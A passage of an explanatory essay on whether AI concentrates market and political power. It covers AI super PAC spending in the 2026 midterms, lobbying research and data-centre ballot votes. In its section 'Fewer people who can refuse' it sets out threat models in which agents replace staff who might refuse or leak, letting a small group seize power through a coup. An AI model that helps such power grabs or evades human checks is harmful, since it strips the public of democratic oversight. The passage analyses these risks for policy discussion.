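Other research is less clear. McCarty and Shahshahani (2023), whom Cowgill and colleagues cite, found no strong link between concentration in an industry and concentration in its lobbying. Equitable Growth's *New research suggests connections between market concentration* points out that much lobbying goes unreported and that merged firms may gain influence in other ways. Lobbying expenses are also small for large companies, and spending more does not prove that a firm got the rules it wanted.

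### The AI industry in the 2026 elections

The AI industry spent far more, and more openly, on the November 2026 congressional elections, mostly through super PACs with differing aims. These committees may spend unlimited amounts but may not coordinate with candidates. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) puts the total for AI-focused super PACs at $72.3 million. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) uses a different tracker and gives $79 million across 68 seats.

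| Group | Main sources of money | Aim | General election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna | Light regulation, with one federal law that overrides state laws | Lost all three competitive races it entered |
| Public First | Anthropic, which gave $40 million to its non-profit arm | Binding safety rules for leading AI companies | Its Democrats won, its Republicans mostly lost |
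| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | AI workers, teachers' unions, Democratic donors | Make the industry's money a liability for candidates | All ten candidates they opposed lost |

Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, so many of these Republicans would probably have lost anyway. Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from that of the Democratic wave.

A primary is a better test because all the candidates belong to one party. In June Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-written the state's AI safety law. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future may have helped defeat Bores, but the winner did not oppose regulation either.

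Super PACs can also influence politicians who fear becoming the next target. In 2024 the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, Fairshake, took credit for defeating Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio. The industry spent $64 million to keep him out of the Senate in 2026, but he won. Of twelve competitive races decided by the next morning, crypto and AI groups had backed the loser in nine (White, 2026, *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*). Fairshake claimed to have backed the winner in about 92 percent of its races, but it won all 74 in which its candidate was the favourite and only 10 of 18 competitive ones (White, 2026, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*). Its high success rate mostly reflects spending on candidates who would have won anyway.

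Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expects members of Congress to fear the AI industry's money less. He thinks they will pass a law with tough safety standards and mandatory testing early next year, although President Trump would have to sign it. Some lawmakers had become wary of the money before election day. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, describes how AI groups changed their tactics because of a backlash in both parties.

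The industry got some of what it wanted despite losing elections. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) explains that Leading the Future's donors hoped to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who pushed them. In December 2025, Trump had already ordered federal officials to challenge state AI laws in court. *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* describes the order as a challenge to voters in states from California to South Dakota. The timing does not prove that the companies brought about the order, but Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, was a venture capitalist who shared their view. Such access to officials may help companies more than a super PAC does.

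The $40 million Anthropic spent in favour of regulation was about a quarter of 1 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026, so it can afford to back many losing campaigns. Leading the Future's backers argue that rules entrench incumbents, and a large company can pay for compliance more easily than a small one. Even a sincere campaign for safety could therefore strengthen the market power of the company that pays for it.

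### Fewer people who can refuse

A company's own staff can limit what it does. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, and Google let the contract expire. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and the board brought him back within days.

Agents could weaken this limit by doing the work of people who might refuse. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), which examines AI systems that companies use internally before anyone outside sees them, warns that a company could gain abilities that used to belong to states, such as advanced intelligence analysis and cyberweapons, without democratic checks. It also argues that a coup used to need many conspirators, but a small group with very capable AI might be able to carry one out alone.

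Suppose a harmful project needs 500 people, and each has an independent 2 percent chance of telling outsiders. The chance that nobody does is 0.98^500, or about 1 in 24,000. If agents do most of the work and only 20 people know about it, the chance is 0.98^20, or about two in three. Real people influence one another and may keep quiet out of loyalty, but secrecy gets easier as the number of people falls.

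The same applies to governments. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) points out that rulers cannot antagonise their police and soldiers too much, since they can overthrow their rulers or stand aside while others do. Automated surveillance and weapons would reduce rulers' need for police and soldiers. Rulers could also predict and stop protests before they became large enough to matter.

Some of the conditions for this exist. Brandon Thomas's ArtCraft grew out of one engineer's work with agents, although many outsiders helped. At the company that He and colleagues studied, people came to review a smaller share of code changes, so fewer people would notice one that should not be there. But AI workers still oppose their employers in public, and some paid for Guardrails Alliance's campaigns against industry-backed candidates. Agents may also refuse harmful work or leave records of it. The danger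 of a coup depends on what future systems might do, not on anything a company has done so far.

### Whether cheap software spreads power or gathers it

One argument that cheap software spreads power is that it helps small organisations and individuals. A small company can replace Salesforce with its own program, a council can leave a vendor with help from an AI agent, and a programmer can copy a dominant product and give it away. Malo and colleagues make this argument about customers, and the British MPs make it about public bodies. According to Gage, the investors behind Leading the Future claim more broadly that AI brings abundance as long as regulation does not protect incumbents.

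There is evidence that organisations are building software instead of buying it, but it mostly concerns small purchases. Many organisations in McKinsey's survey had skipped a purchase, yet packaged software was gaining share of American software investment in 2025. Organisations that build their own programs also come to depend on an AI supplier, though often less than they would depend on a software supplier through a subscription. If the AI supplier cuts them off, a finished program that does not call an AI model keeps running, and they can use another supplier's agent to maintain it.

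The opposing case starts from what cheap code does not supply. A few companies already own the largest networks, delivery systems and data centres, and running many agents takes many chips. Narayanan and Kapur cite Kshirsagar, who expects customers to get locked in mainly through alliances between cloud companies and AI companies, such as Microsoft with OpenAI and Amazon with Anthropic. They also think competition authorities have focused too much on chips, data centres and models, and too little on the products AI companies build on top.

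*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that if growth keeps accelerating, a leader pulls further ahead of a follower on the same path, even though the leader does nothing better. When output doubles every eight years, a one-year lead makes the leader 9 percent larger. When it doubles every year, the same lead makes the leader twice as large, and when it doubles every six months, four times as large. The leader might then use its temporary advantage to seize resources that nobody has exploited yet and make its lead permanent.

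According to the OECD, leads in AI have usually lasted only a few months so far. With a doubling time of six months, a three-month lead amounts to a 41 percent advantage. That could be enough to win customers, but open-weight models and rivals with nearly as much money make it hard to shut everyone else out. The argument that market concentration leads to concentration of power would be much stronger if one company kept its best models to itself and used them to speed up its research.

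Spreading AI widely also has dangers. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that governments may find it harder to monitor powerful capabilities when many people have them, and considers neither concentrated nor widespread access automatically safe. It argues that concentration alone does not show that people will permanently lose power. Anyone who predicts this has to explain how a company's influence becomes harmful and why courts, elections or competitors fail to correct it.

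The November elections were one such correction, and voters also used them to limit the scarce assets directly, voting against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures by Gage's count. Hashim cites a warning from Goldman Sachs that temporary bans could affect about 45 percent of the data centre capacity planned in the United States. Such bans slow the largest AI companies, but they also make existing data centres scarcer, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google own many of those.
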